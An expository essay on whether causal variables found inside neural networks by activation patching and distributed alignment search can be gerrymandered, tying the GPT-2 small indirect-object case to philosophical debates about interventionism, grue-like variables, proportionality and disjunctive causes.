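# Gerrymandered and disjunctive variables in causal explanations of neural networks

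## What a causal variable is, and how one is sought inside a neural network

A causal explanation of a neural network is a claim that the network's output depends on some variable inside it, meaning a quantity that can take different values. Researchers can test this claim directly by stopping the computation partway, overwriting some of its numbers and letting the rest run. If the output changes, the variable they overwrote counts as a cause of it. A known weakness of this test is that some variables pass it even though they look like arbitrary combinations of unrelated things. Philosophers call these variables gerrymandered, after voting districts drawn to produce a desired result.

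Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report what may be a case of this. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences that begin "When Mary and John went to the store" and go on "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the model usually scores it well above "John". At one point in its computation, the model produces a list of 3,072 numbers. The researchers used a trained search to find a single direction in the space of such lists. When they took the value along that direction from a sentence with the two names in the other order and copied it into the original run, the gap between the scores shrank by 46.7% on average. When they copied all 3,072 numbers from the other sentence, that direction included, the gap grew by 8%. In a second task, the recall of facts, copying the value along directions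 found in the same way changed the model's answer, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while copying the whole list had almost no effect.

By the intervention test, then, the direction is a cause of the model's preference, while the list that contains it is at most a weak cause with the opposite effect. The network may use the direction, or the search may have constructed it. Which is right depends partly on what counts as a causal variable.

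### Causes as handles

The test comes from the interventionist account of causation, whose best-known version is James Woodward's. On this account, X causes Y if at least one intervention on X, in at least one set of circumstances, would change Y (Franklin-Hall 2016, *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*). An intervention is a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why this restriction is needed. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings a storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but turning the needle by hand does not bring one. The same entry lists four conditions for an intervention. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when patients recover because they were given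 a pill rather than because of the drug in it. It must not be caused by something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged.

These conditions are hard to meet outside the laboratory but easy to meet inside a neural network. A researcher sets the number directly, everything computed earlier stays the same, and the network's fixed weights determine everything computed later.

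The account is much less strict about what X may be. As Franklin-Hall reports Woodward's view, a variable only needs at least two possible values. It does not have to be natural, and it may even seem gerrymandered. Her example is a car that crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour. One variable has the values "50" and "20", and another has "over 30" and "not over 30". Intervening on either one changes whether the car crashes, so both are causes, and the basic account gives no reason to prefer one. Some interventionists also require a coherent idea of what it would mean to change the variable from one value to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven. Nobody has a coherent idea of changing a raven into a kitten, so under this requirement the variable cannot be a cause. The requirement excludes little in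 a network, where a researcher can change any number to any other value.

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) observes that researchers who use different variables will often reach different conclusions about what causes what. He assumes that some choices are better than others, and defends several criteria for choosing, in addition to the basic test. Choosing variables is less of a problem than it might be in medicine or economics, because researchers already have variables that have proved useful, such as blood pressure or the price of bread. Nobody has such variables for the inside of a language model. A list of 3,072 numbers has infinitely many directions, and each of them defines a variable with more than two values.

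### Where the numbers are

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network most language models use. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 12 layers. At each token position, it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

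Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. First, the attention heads (12 per layer in this model) move information from one token's stream to another's. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It takes the 768 numbers, expands them into 3,072, applies a fixed non-linear function to each, multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_out, and adds the resulting 768 numbers back to the stream. An activation is the vector that a network computes at any one of these places for a given input. The list in the opening case is the activation inside the MLP layer of layer 8, just before W_out.

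Those 3,072 numbers affect the rest of the network only through W_out, which loses much of the information in them. A smaller example is the matrix W = (1, 1), which takes two inputs and outputs their sum. Moving from (3, 1) to (4, 0) changes both inputs but leaves the output at 4. This move is along the direction (1, −1), and no move along that direction changes the output. The line through (1, −1) is the null space of W, the set of directions that W maps to zero. The row space is the perpendicular line, through (1, 1), and only movement along this line can change the output. Every activation is the sum of a part in the null space and a part in the row space. For example, (3, 1) is (2, 2) plus (1, −1), and the output of 4 comes entirely from (2, 2).

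In GPT-2 small, W_out turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, as Makelov and colleagues point out. The activation can vary from sentence to sentence along any of these dimensions without affecting later computation in the model.

### Patching a direction, and patching everything

Patching means running the network on one input, the base, while replacing part of an activation with its value on another input, the source. Let b be the activation on the base input, a the activation on the source input, and v a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation on v, written v·a, is its coordinate along that direction. Patching along v gives

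new activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The new activation has the source's coordinate along v and the base's coordinates along every direction at right angles to v.

For example, suppose the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is b = (1, 2) and the source activation is a = (3, 3). The projections onto v are 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 for the source and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 for the base. The difference is 2, so the new activation is (1, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 3.6). If the next layer multiplies by the matrix W = (1, 1), the output rises from 3 to 5.8. Patching along the null-space direction v = (0.707, −0.707) instead moves the activation from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5), and the output stays at 3. To patch a subspace, which has several axes, one does the same for each axis.

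Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation at the chosen place. In the example, it would replace (1, 2) with (3, 3) and change the output to 6. In a typical use, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher stores one component's activation from that run. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps to carry the landmark's location.

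Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, stress that whole-state patching involves no learning. The researcher chooses no direction, and no training could favour one result over another, so the patch transfers only what the network computed at the patched location. Patching every token position of a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided the two inputs have the same length. Patching a single position, or inside one MLP layer, may have a smaller effect or none, because information also travels by other routes. Whole-state patching can show that something in 3,072 numbers matters to the answer, but it can't identify what.

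### Searching for a direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the usual way to be more precise. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with a network small enough to follow by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The hypothesis is that it represents each input as a separate variable and then computes the "and" of the two. The network has two hidden neurons, H1 and H2, and answers "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8. But its input weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both.

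Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Copying the algorithm's first variable from source to base makes both variables true, so the answer should become "true". Copying H1 does not achieve this. H1 goes from −0.34 to 0.60 and H2 stays at 0.94, so the sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, which is still "false". Rotating the hidden pair back by 20 degrees makes its first coordinate exactly the first input. If one copies that coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the sum minus 1.8 is 0.08, which is "true". The network did contain the hypothesised variable, along an axis that is not aligned with either neuron.

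In this network the right angle is known in advance. In a larger one, DAS finds the rotation by training:

1. The researcher writes down a causal model of the task, meaning an algorithm with named variables, and picks a variable to look for and a place in the network to look.
2. For each pair of a base and a source input, the algorithm gives the output that should follow if this variable had its source value and everything else stayed as in the base.
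3. The program multiplies both activations by a rotation matrix, replaces the first few coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network.
4. A loss function measures how far the resulting output lies from the predicted one. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss, over many pairs, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

If the researcher replaces only one coordinate, this is patching along v, with v chosen by training. The hypothesis comes first and the search for its location second, an order for which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the label "what-then-where". Nothing in the loss refers to how the network ordinarily arrives at its answer. The loss depends only on the output after the patch. (The map need not be a rotation, either; the method makes sense for any invertible map that gradient descent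 can train, and very flexible maps bring trouble of their own.)

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. An IIA of 100% for every variable means that the network's output matched the causal model's after every patch tried. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to output "true" when two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). They tested whether the network first computes whether each pair matches. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for those two variables, while the best search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%.

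Their other experiment shows why a perfect score should be interpreted cautiously. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, and looked for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100%. A second rotation, within that subspace, split it almost perfectly into two smaller subspaces that held the identities of the two words. Under patching, the original subspace behaved as an entailment variable should, but the researchers interpreted it as two separate word labels. The same check found no such split in the matching task.

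### Which name came first

The sentences about Mary and John come from the indirect object identification task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues used in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to work out how GPT-2 small handles a simple piece of language. Each sentence introduces two names, repeats one as the giver (the subject), and stops where the other name (the indirect object) should come. The model scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Accuracy is lower when the right name must score above every other word, since some third word can outrank both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on this stricter measure.

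Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer a later group, the name movers, away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The steering signal mostly encodes whether the name to ignore came first or second, which depends on whether the sentence opened with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". The task therefore suggests a hypothesised variable with two values, the position of the indirect object. It can probably be found after the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and before the main name movers in layers 9 and 10.

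Makelov and colleagues ran DAS for this variable in two places within that stretch, and tested the results on names, objects, places and sentence patterns not used in training. In the residual stream after layer 8, patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 140.7%, broadly in line with the 123.6% reduction from patching the whole activation. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. The second place was the MLP in layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found that the model still did the task well after they disabled any one MLP layer other than the first, so there was little reason to expect the variable there. DAS still returned a direction, which is the one described in the opening case.

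The patch removed nearly half of the preference but reversed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues defend measuring the change in preference because several components contribute to the choice in this task, so a component that consistently accounts for half of the shift is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. That seems fair, and the facts task, where answers did change, supports their argument. The direction is suspicious because of the contrast with whole-state patching, not because of its low accuracy.

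### A working definition

The direction mixes thousands of neurons, but mixing neurons doesn't make a variable gerrymandered. In the little "and" network, the single neuron H1 mixes the two inputs, and recovering either input takes a combination of H1 and H2. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special standing. The basic test of intervention doesn't separate the good variable from the bad one here either. Raising H1 from −0.34 to 1.34 on the input (0, 1) changes the answer from "false" to "true", so H1 is a cause by Woodward's standard, just as the rotated coordinate is.

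As a working definition, a gerrymandered variable is one whose values group or combine unrelated states, so that it passes a formal test without marking a real division in the system. The test might be that intervening on the variable changes the output, or that the variable has a high IIA. A natural variable does mark a real division. The best-known related example is Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. The definition deliberately gives no criterion for "unrelated" or "real division". Makelov and colleagues regard their MLP direction as an illusion because it joins two parts that do nothing alone, but whether that makes the parts unrelated, or the division unreal, depends on the criterion used.

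## Grue-like variables: one causal system described in two ways

Goodman's discussion of "grue" in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955) shows why we can't rule out variables just because their definitions look gerrymandered, as the definition of "grue" does.

An object is grue if it is green and examined before a future date t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Yet people treat these emeralds as evidence that all emeralds are green, not that all emeralds are grue, which would make any emerald not examined before t blue.

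The natural complaint is that "grue" is an either-or with a date in it and "green" is not. Goodman's answer needs a second invented word. An object is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define the ordinary colours:

- green: examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen
- blue: examined before t and bleen, or not examined before t and grue

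These definitions have exactly the same form as the other two. In this vocabulary "green" is the either-or with a date in it. The complaint applies to whichever pair of words one defines second, so logical form alone cannot convict "grue". (David Lewis's reply, that some properties are simply more natural than others, appeals to something beyond form.)

*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) describes one of the most popular answers to the puzzle. On this answer, if nobody had observed a certain green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. This connects the puzzle to causation, because changing whether anyone observes the emerald would change whether it is grue but not whether it is green. But nobody has checked the colour of an emerald while it was unobserved, so saying that it would still have been green already extends "green", rather than "grue",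 to an unobserved case. In a causal system, one can at least make the change and look at the result, but one still has to decide what counts as changing a single variable.

### A causal link that disappears

Suppose that Y = 2X + E, where X and E are independent and both cause Y. Now define Y* = Y − 2X, which equals E. Changing either X or Y* leaves the other unchanged, so there is no causal link in the description that uses X and Y*. This description keeps all the information in the original, because Y can be recovered as Y* + 2X.

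Let X = 1 and E = 3, so that Y = 5 and Y* = 3. Each act below has a translation:

| Act | Result as (X, Y) | Result as (X, Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Set X to 2 and let Y respond | (2, 7) | (2, 3) |
| Set Y to 9 and leave X at 1 | (1, 9) | (1, 7) |
| Hold Y at 9 and set X to 2 | (2, 9) | (2, 5) |
| Hold Y* at 7 and set X to 2 | (2, 11) | (2, 7) |

The two descriptions cover the same events in every row but differ in what counts as holding a variable fixed. Holding Y at 9 means making Y* follow the rule 9 − 2X, and holding Y* at 7 means making Y follow the rule 7 + 2X. Each intervention looks like setting a variable to a constant in its own vocabulary and like imposing a contrived rule in the other. Similarly, "green" and "grue" each look contrived when defined in terms of the other.

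"X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y*" are both true, and they don't contradict each other because Y and Y* are different variables. But describing the system with X and Y* instead of X and Y turns Y's dependence on X from a causal link into part of a definition.

A defender of Y* can answer an objection based on timing. Suppose Y takes a moment to respond to X. When X goes from 1 to 2, Y is still 5, so Y* drops to 1, and it returns to 3 once Y reaches 7. This makes Y* look like a composite that changes along with X. But the defender can describe the same intervention as changing X and Y* together. On this view, changing X while leaving Y* alone would require raising Y to 7 at the same moment, which is two interventions in terms of X and Y but only one in terms of X and Y*.

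### Moving one particle or two

The general treatment of such cases begins with Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007). Spirtes takes two particles on a line, at positions P1 and P2. Each stays where it is unless something moves it, and neither affects the other. He then describes the pair with two mixed variables:

C = 2·P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2·P2

The translation is reversible, since P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both mixed variables, C to 3 and D to 6. Likewise, lowering C from 7 to 4 while leaving D at 8 moves both particles, the first from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4. Whether a change is local depends on the description, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either description. Rotating the axes of a network's hidden layer is also a reversible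 change of variables.

Matters get worse when the original system contains a causal link. Spirtes lets A cause B through the equation B = 3A + e, with e an independent error term, and mixes the two in the same way, as C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. Once the system has settled, the translated equations are

C = D − e_C and D = (4/3)·C + (1/3)·e_D

where e_C and e_D are the translated error terms. A single arrow from A to B has become a loop in which C and D each depend on the other. The usual reading of such a loop is that each variable keeps adjusting to the other until both come to rest. With these coefficients that process would blow up, because each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by 4/3. The actual system comes to rest after one step.

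For Spirtes, the main problem with using the "wrong" variables is that causal inference becomes harder. Mixed variables tend to introduce loops and correlated errors, and when he wrote, he knew of no search method proven reliable for graphs that have both. This gives researchers a practical reason to prefer A and B, but it doesn't show that claims about C and D are false.

### Can interventions or simplicity choose?

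*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term. Eberhardt concedes that a translated variable in one of his examples is open to suspicion, because it more or less dies out after its initial action. He sets this concern aside because he goes on to show, using more common models, that the problem is quite general. The extension covers systems whose errors stay constant while the system settles, but Eberhardt does not know whether the same results hold for models that draw new errors at every time step.

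He then explores how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, may help to select one set of variables. For interventions, he assumes a favourable case in which the system settles into an equilibrium after each one. He reasons that if these equilibria do not identify the variables, an approach based on equilibria cannot work for a system that never settles.

The best argument for using interventions to select the right variables is probably physical. Spirtes points out that the two particles are in different places. Changing C without changing D requires moving both particles at once, by amounts that depend on their positions, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to coordinate this reliably. Moving one particle needs no such coordination, so P1 and P2 seem to be the right variables.

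Spirtes nevertheless rejects this as a general criterion. Predictions about an intervention's effects do not depend on whether anyone can carry out the intervention reliably or on purpose. Real actions, such as passing a law or giving a drug, may well change a mixture of variables while leaving those variables in some fixed relation. And in many sciences the variables, like inflation and GDP in economics, do not occupy separate places. The physical argument is even weaker inside a neural network, where one line of code can shift thousands of numbers together as easily as one.

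Testing the two descriptions by intervention also risks circularity. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that, under one seemingly natural account of when an action counts as an intervention in a model, every causal Bayesian network (a diagram of causal arrows with matching probabilities) that fits the passive observations also passes every test by intervention. In the particle example, if moving the first particle changes both C and D, someone who believes that C and D are causally separate can keep that belief by saying that the act intervened on both. To rule out this reply, one must specify in advance which acts are interventions on which variable, but the two descriptions differ on exactly that. The paper also proves that any non-circular account of interventions must violate at least one of a certain set of natural requirements.

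Experiments can leave a choice open for other reasons too. Eberhardt's *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013) presents a concrete case in which more than one causal structure remains possible after exhaustive experiments. He thinks such cases count against the interventionist account because it depends on further assumptions that it does not spell out.

Simplicity does no better in the small example. It favours A and B over the loop between C and D, which seems right, but it also favours X and Y*, with no arrow, over X and Y, with one. In any linear system without loops, the same kind of subtraction can remove every arrow, because subtracting what each variable's causes contribute leaves only unconnected error terms. Consistently preferring the fewest arrows would therefore remove the causal structure that the preference was supposed to reveal. One could also count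 the complexity of the definitions, so that the "− 2X" in Y* counts against it. But if Y* is taken as the starting variable, Y has the more complex definition, because it contains "+ 2X".

A statistical criterion does somewhat better. The causal Markov assumption implies that variables with no causal connection, direct or through a common cause, are statistically independent. If the two particles' positions are independent and have the same variance, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, though neither causes the other. Spirtes argues that the positions are not their common cause either, because C and D only redescribe the positions at the same moment. So C and D violate the assumption, while P1 and P2 satisfy it. But other mixtures of the positions also satisfy it. If the positions are also normally distributed, their sum and difference are independent of each other, and Spirtes notes that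 linear systems of this kind always allow infinitely many such sets of variables. Independence may be more informative with other distributions, and Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, break the data into independent components to detect badly defined variables. Even so, the assumption gives no basis for choosing between Y and Y*. Both pairs satisfy it, since X and Y are dependent and causally linked, while X and Y* are independent and have no causal link.

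### Causes relative to a set of variables

If we can choose the variables, causal claims may need to specify the choice. In another of Spirtes's examples, A and B are two unconnected switches, and C records whether their positions differ. In the set {C, A}, changing C alone means leaving A as it is and flipping B. In the set {C, B}, it means flipping A. If C is the only variable, the choice of variables doesn't determine which of these acts is the intervention on C, and a randomised experiment would not reveal the ambiguity.

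Woodward's original definitions, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), are relative to a set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set if some intervention on X changes Y while interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and changes to X make a difference to Y through that chain. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that this makes causation depend on one's perspective. Woodward replied in 2008 that the definition gives the conditions for a set to correctly represent X as a cause of Y, and that X is a cause of Y, without reference to a particular set, if at least one set meets those conditions.

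McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, explains that this reply works only if adding variables can never turn a cause back into a non-cause. Strevens thought it could, and gave the example of an experimenter who gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, which also damages their hearts. If the variable set contains only bottled water and heart disease, the salt appears to be an intervention on water, and water appears to cause heart disease. Adding hardened arteries to the set shows that the salt affects the heart without going through water, so water no longer appears to be a cause. McCain rejects this argument, and he seems to be right. Salt hardens arteries whether or not the set includes them, so feeding people salt is not an intervention on bottled water in either case.

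*Woodward and variable relativity* (2018) also agrees with McCain on this point, but finds Woodward's account too permissive without restrictions. If X only has to cause Z relative to "some set" of variables, any two variables would qualify. For example, suppose X = 1 and Z = 4 are unconnected, and we add W = X + Z to the set. If we hold W at 5 and raise X to 2, Z has to fall to 3, so X looks like a direct cause of Z relative to {X, Z, W}.

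A defender can reply that keeping W at 5 required changing Z, or can require that every variable in a set be independently settable. Either reply rules out {X, Z, W}. But {X, W} meets the independence requirement, and there X counts as a cause of W merely because W includes it. The equation W = X + Z has the same form as Y = 2X + E, so something outside the variable set must determine that the first is a definition and the second a causal law. The pair {X, Y*} also meets the requirement, since one can set X and Y* to any two values.

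Unlike Woodward, Parkkinen (2022) argues that causal claims should stay relative to a set of variables. The argument uses a case where two effects cancel. Suppose R = 2P and Q = 6P − 3R. Raising P by 1 adds 6 to Q directly and subtracts 6 through R, so changing P alone never changes Q. If something holds R fixed, changing P does change Q. Exercise is a roughly similar real case, since it heats the body but also causes sweating, which cools it. Under Woodward's 2008 wording, P is a cause of Q without qualification, because it is one relative to {P, Q, R}. Someone who knew this but had never heard of R would have a true causal belief but no idea how to change Q. That is awkward for a theory meant to connect causal knowledge with control. Parkkinen instead says that P is a cause of Q relative to {P, Q, R} but not relative to {P, Q}.

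Parkkinen argues that an intervention has to come from outside the system it changes, and a set of variables that included everything would have no outside. This is a reply to the objection that {P, Q} is just an inadequate set and that the real causal facts are those of the complete one. Causation is still not a matter of opinion, because once someone has drawn the boundary of the system, what changes what depends on the world. In a neural network the boundary is unusually clear, with the weights and activations inside it and the researcher outside, but the choice of variables within it remains open. There is a causal link relative to {X, Y} and none relative to {X, Y*}. Both claims are true on the relative view, which does not rank the sets.

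## Disjunctive variables and why the test of intervention lets them in

A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets sees a scarlet one and pecks. Stephen Yablo, who introduced the example in 1992, held that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet, since it would have pecked at any other shade of red. Franklin-Hall adds that the pigeon might peck if someone tickled its chin or offered it food. A third possible explanation is then that the pigeon pecked because it either saw a red target, was tickled or was offered food.

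This explanation passes the test of intervention. Let Trigger be a variable with two values, "at least one of the three" and "none of the three". Changing Trigger from the first value to the second stops the pecking, so Trigger is a cause of the pecking by Woodward's standard. But it explains the pecking badly, because someone who knew only that Trigger was the cause would not know whether colour played any part in the pecking.

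Trigger passes the test because the test requires only one change in a variable that changes the effect, and a variable assembled from causes of pecking is bound to have one. "Saw red or heard a whistle" also passes, although whistling does nothing to this pigeon, because a change from neither to red starts the pecking. Most events could have come about in several ways (a bat or dynamite will break a vase), so one can build a variable like Trigger for almost any effect. Banning the word "or" wouldn't solve the problem because, as with "grue", which variables need the word depends on the language. Franklin-Hall calls a variable disjunctive if its description needs an "or" in a language that separates causal pathways as ours does.

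### Just enough detail

The usual way to choose among the causes of the pigeon's pecking is proportionality, the principle that a cause should include as much detail as makes a difference to the effect, and no more. In Woodward's version, which Franklin-Hall examines, the cause variable should give accurate information about when the effect would and would not occur, and should draw only distinctions that make a difference to it. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails the first requirement, because the pigeon also pecks at crimson, which is not scarlet. A variable with a separate value for every shade fails the second, because a change from taupe to cyan makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets both, because its values match "pecks" and "does not peck" one to one.

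If a variable's only two values are "scarlet" and "cyan", changing one to the other always changes whether the pigeon pecks, so proportionality as stated gives no reason to prefer "red". Franklin-Hall points out that such a variable can always be constructed by pairing the exact state that preceded the effect with any other exact state that would have led to a different outcome.

Scarlet and cyan leave out all the other colours. Woodward himself objects that an explanation in terms of scarlet gives too little information about the full range of conditions under which the pigeon will peck. Franklin-Hall turns this objection into a further requirement, exhaustivity, which requires the values of the cause variable to cover, together, all the circumstances that might bring about the effect or its absence. Adding this requirement favours the disjunctive variable over its rivals.

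| Variable | Value when the pigeon pecked | Other value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | scarlet | cyan | two shades |
| Colour | red | any other colour | all colours |
| Trigger | red, tickling or food | none of these | all colours, tickling and food |

All three variables correspond one to one with pecking. Exhaustivity ranks Colour above Shade because Colour covers more cases, and it ranks Trigger above Colour for the same reason. In a more realistic case, an ecologist explains a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. Exhaustivity would instead favour "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens".

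Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could counterbalance coverage. A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it needs few background conditions. Red needs light and an intact nerve from the eye to cause pecking, while food may need moving air to carry its smell. Trigger needs the conditions for all its alternatives, so it is less stable than Colour, and a compromise between coverage and stability might favour Colour. But one can write the conditions into the variable: "red in good light with a working nerve, or food in moving air, or…". Once every condition is included, no change in the background can break the link to pecking. This variable has the widest possible coverage and the greatest possible stability, so no compromise is needed. It is also nearly vacuous, since citing it amounts to saying that the pigeon pecked because it was in one of the situations in which it would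 peck.

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need to limit which variables count, but she doubts both limits she considers. The first is to require natural variables, but philosophers have explained little if they simply take these from the sciences. The second, which follows John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate, but then the best explanation depends on the tools available at the time.

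### What the replies take for granted

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionists never had a reason to prefer Trigger. On their view, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Turning the target cyan is one way of making it not red, so someone who knows that pecking depends on Colour already knows everything they could learn from Shade, and also knows about green and crimson.

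Trigger is not related to Colour in this way. Someone who knows only that pecking depends on Trigger can't tell whether changing the colour alone would have stopped the pecking, because for all they know the pigeon was responding to a tickle. Blanchard argues that changing the colour alone is not even an intervention on Trigger. It would have switched Trigger off on this occasion, but only because nobody was tickling or feeding the pigeon, and an intervention on Trigger has to control those things too. He therefore restricts exhaustivity so that an explanation improves when it covers more alternatives to the same circumstance, such as more colours of one target, but not when it covers separate circumstances.

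This blocks the move to Trigger but does not yet make Colour the better explanation. Blanchard therefore adds a principle he calls Specificity, which counts against an explanation that suggests interventions that would have had no effect. Trigger suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the pecking, and on this occasion it would not have. Woodward's own reply, as Blanchard reports it, concerns general patterns rather than single events. A diagram with separate arrows from colour, tickling and food to pecking shows that blindfolding the pigeon would break the link from colour but leave the other two intact, whereas a single arrow from Trigger hides this.

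Blanchard says he needs no naturalness requirement, because the problem with Trigger is that it mixes aspects of the world that can vary separately. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* contains the objection that, leaving food aside, Trigger can be redefined as "red, or tickled without red". This is still the same variable, but its alternatives now exclude each other, just as scarlet and crimson do.

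The objection seems to apply to Specificity as well. Blanchard has to show that his principle does not also favour scarlet over red, so he represents the remaining colours by a variable whose values are "red but not scarlet" and "neither red nor cyan". Setting this variable to its second value stops the pecking, so the variable counts as a real target for intervention. But one can represent tickling in the same way, by a variable with the values "tickled without red" and "neither red nor tickled". Setting that variable to its second value also stops the pecking, so Specificity does not count against Trigger.

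A defender could reject the new variable because it can't vary independently of Colour, but that objection doesn't exclude other odd variables, such as "exactly one of red and tickling is present". This variable can vary independently of tickling, since all four combinations are possible. On the occasion in question, switching it off while leaving tickling alone means removing the red, and the pecking stops. Blanchard's principles don't seem to rank this variable below Colour. To do so, he needs a prior list of the aspects of the situation that includes colour and tickling but not "exactly one". That is a weak form of naturalness. It requires no metaphysical theory, but it is a judgement about which divisions are real, and his principles depend on it.

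McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends the stronger view that a variable must be proportional to be a cause at all. The paper answers Franklin-Hall at the earlier step, where scarlet and cyan tied with red. McDonald requires that a variable take exactly one of its values in every situation under consideration. A paint chip might ordinarily be beige, so a variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" fails. Near a factory that makes chips in just those two colours, the variable would pass, and the chip's being scarlet would be a proportional cause.

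McDonald does not discuss Trigger, and these two conditions don't exclude it, because in every situation either at least one trigger is present or none is. In a closer example, Socrates could drink hemlock and eat it at the same meal, so McDonald puts drinking and eating in separate variables. If his jailer can afford only one, they may share a variable, and the proportional cause of death becomes consuming hemlock. By the same reasoning, if red and tickling are listed as separate values, they belong in separate variables. But Trigger merges them into one value, as "consuming" merges drinking and eating.

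McDonald assumes at the outset that the values of a variable are properties of one thing and belong to one given type, such as colour. This assumption does exclude Trigger, because the redness of a target and the tickling of a pigeon don't meet it. McDonald gives no test for what counts as a type, so the assumption also relies on naturalness, which does more to exclude variables like Trigger than the two official conditions do.

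### A variable that disables the test

Trigger is an unwanted extra cause, but it doesn't stop other variables from counting as causes. In *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) constructs disjunctive variables that are more serious because they create a problem for the definition of an intervention. In the version she uses, an intervention on X must not be correlated, for any reason, with another cause of Y that bypasses X.

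Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a patient's headache causes a rash, and removes the headache with a painkiller. The patient is allergic to apples. Let the variable Z equal 1 if the patient eats apples or takes no painkiller, and 0 otherwise.

Z is a cause of the rash. If the patient has taken the painkiller and eaten no apples, Z is 0. Drinking a glass of apple juice changes Z to 1 and causes the rash, by a path that doesn't go through the headache. Z is also correlated with the painkiller, because the painkiller is part of Z's definition. Giving the painkiller therefore doesn't meet the definition of an intervention on the headache. One can build a similar variable for any other way of removing the headache by taking another cause of the rash and adding "or the researcher does not intervene in this way". No act then qualifies as an intervention on the headache, so the headache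 can't count as a cause of the rash, even if it is one.

Hoffmann-Kolss argues that exempting correlations that arise purely from logic makes things worse, because the test also requires the researcher to hold other causes fixed. Suppose the patient has a headache, has taken no painkiller and has eaten no apples, so that Z is 1. Once the patient takes the painkiller, they can keep Z at 1 only by eating an apple. The rash then appears, so the headache looks like a cause of it even if the two are unconnected.

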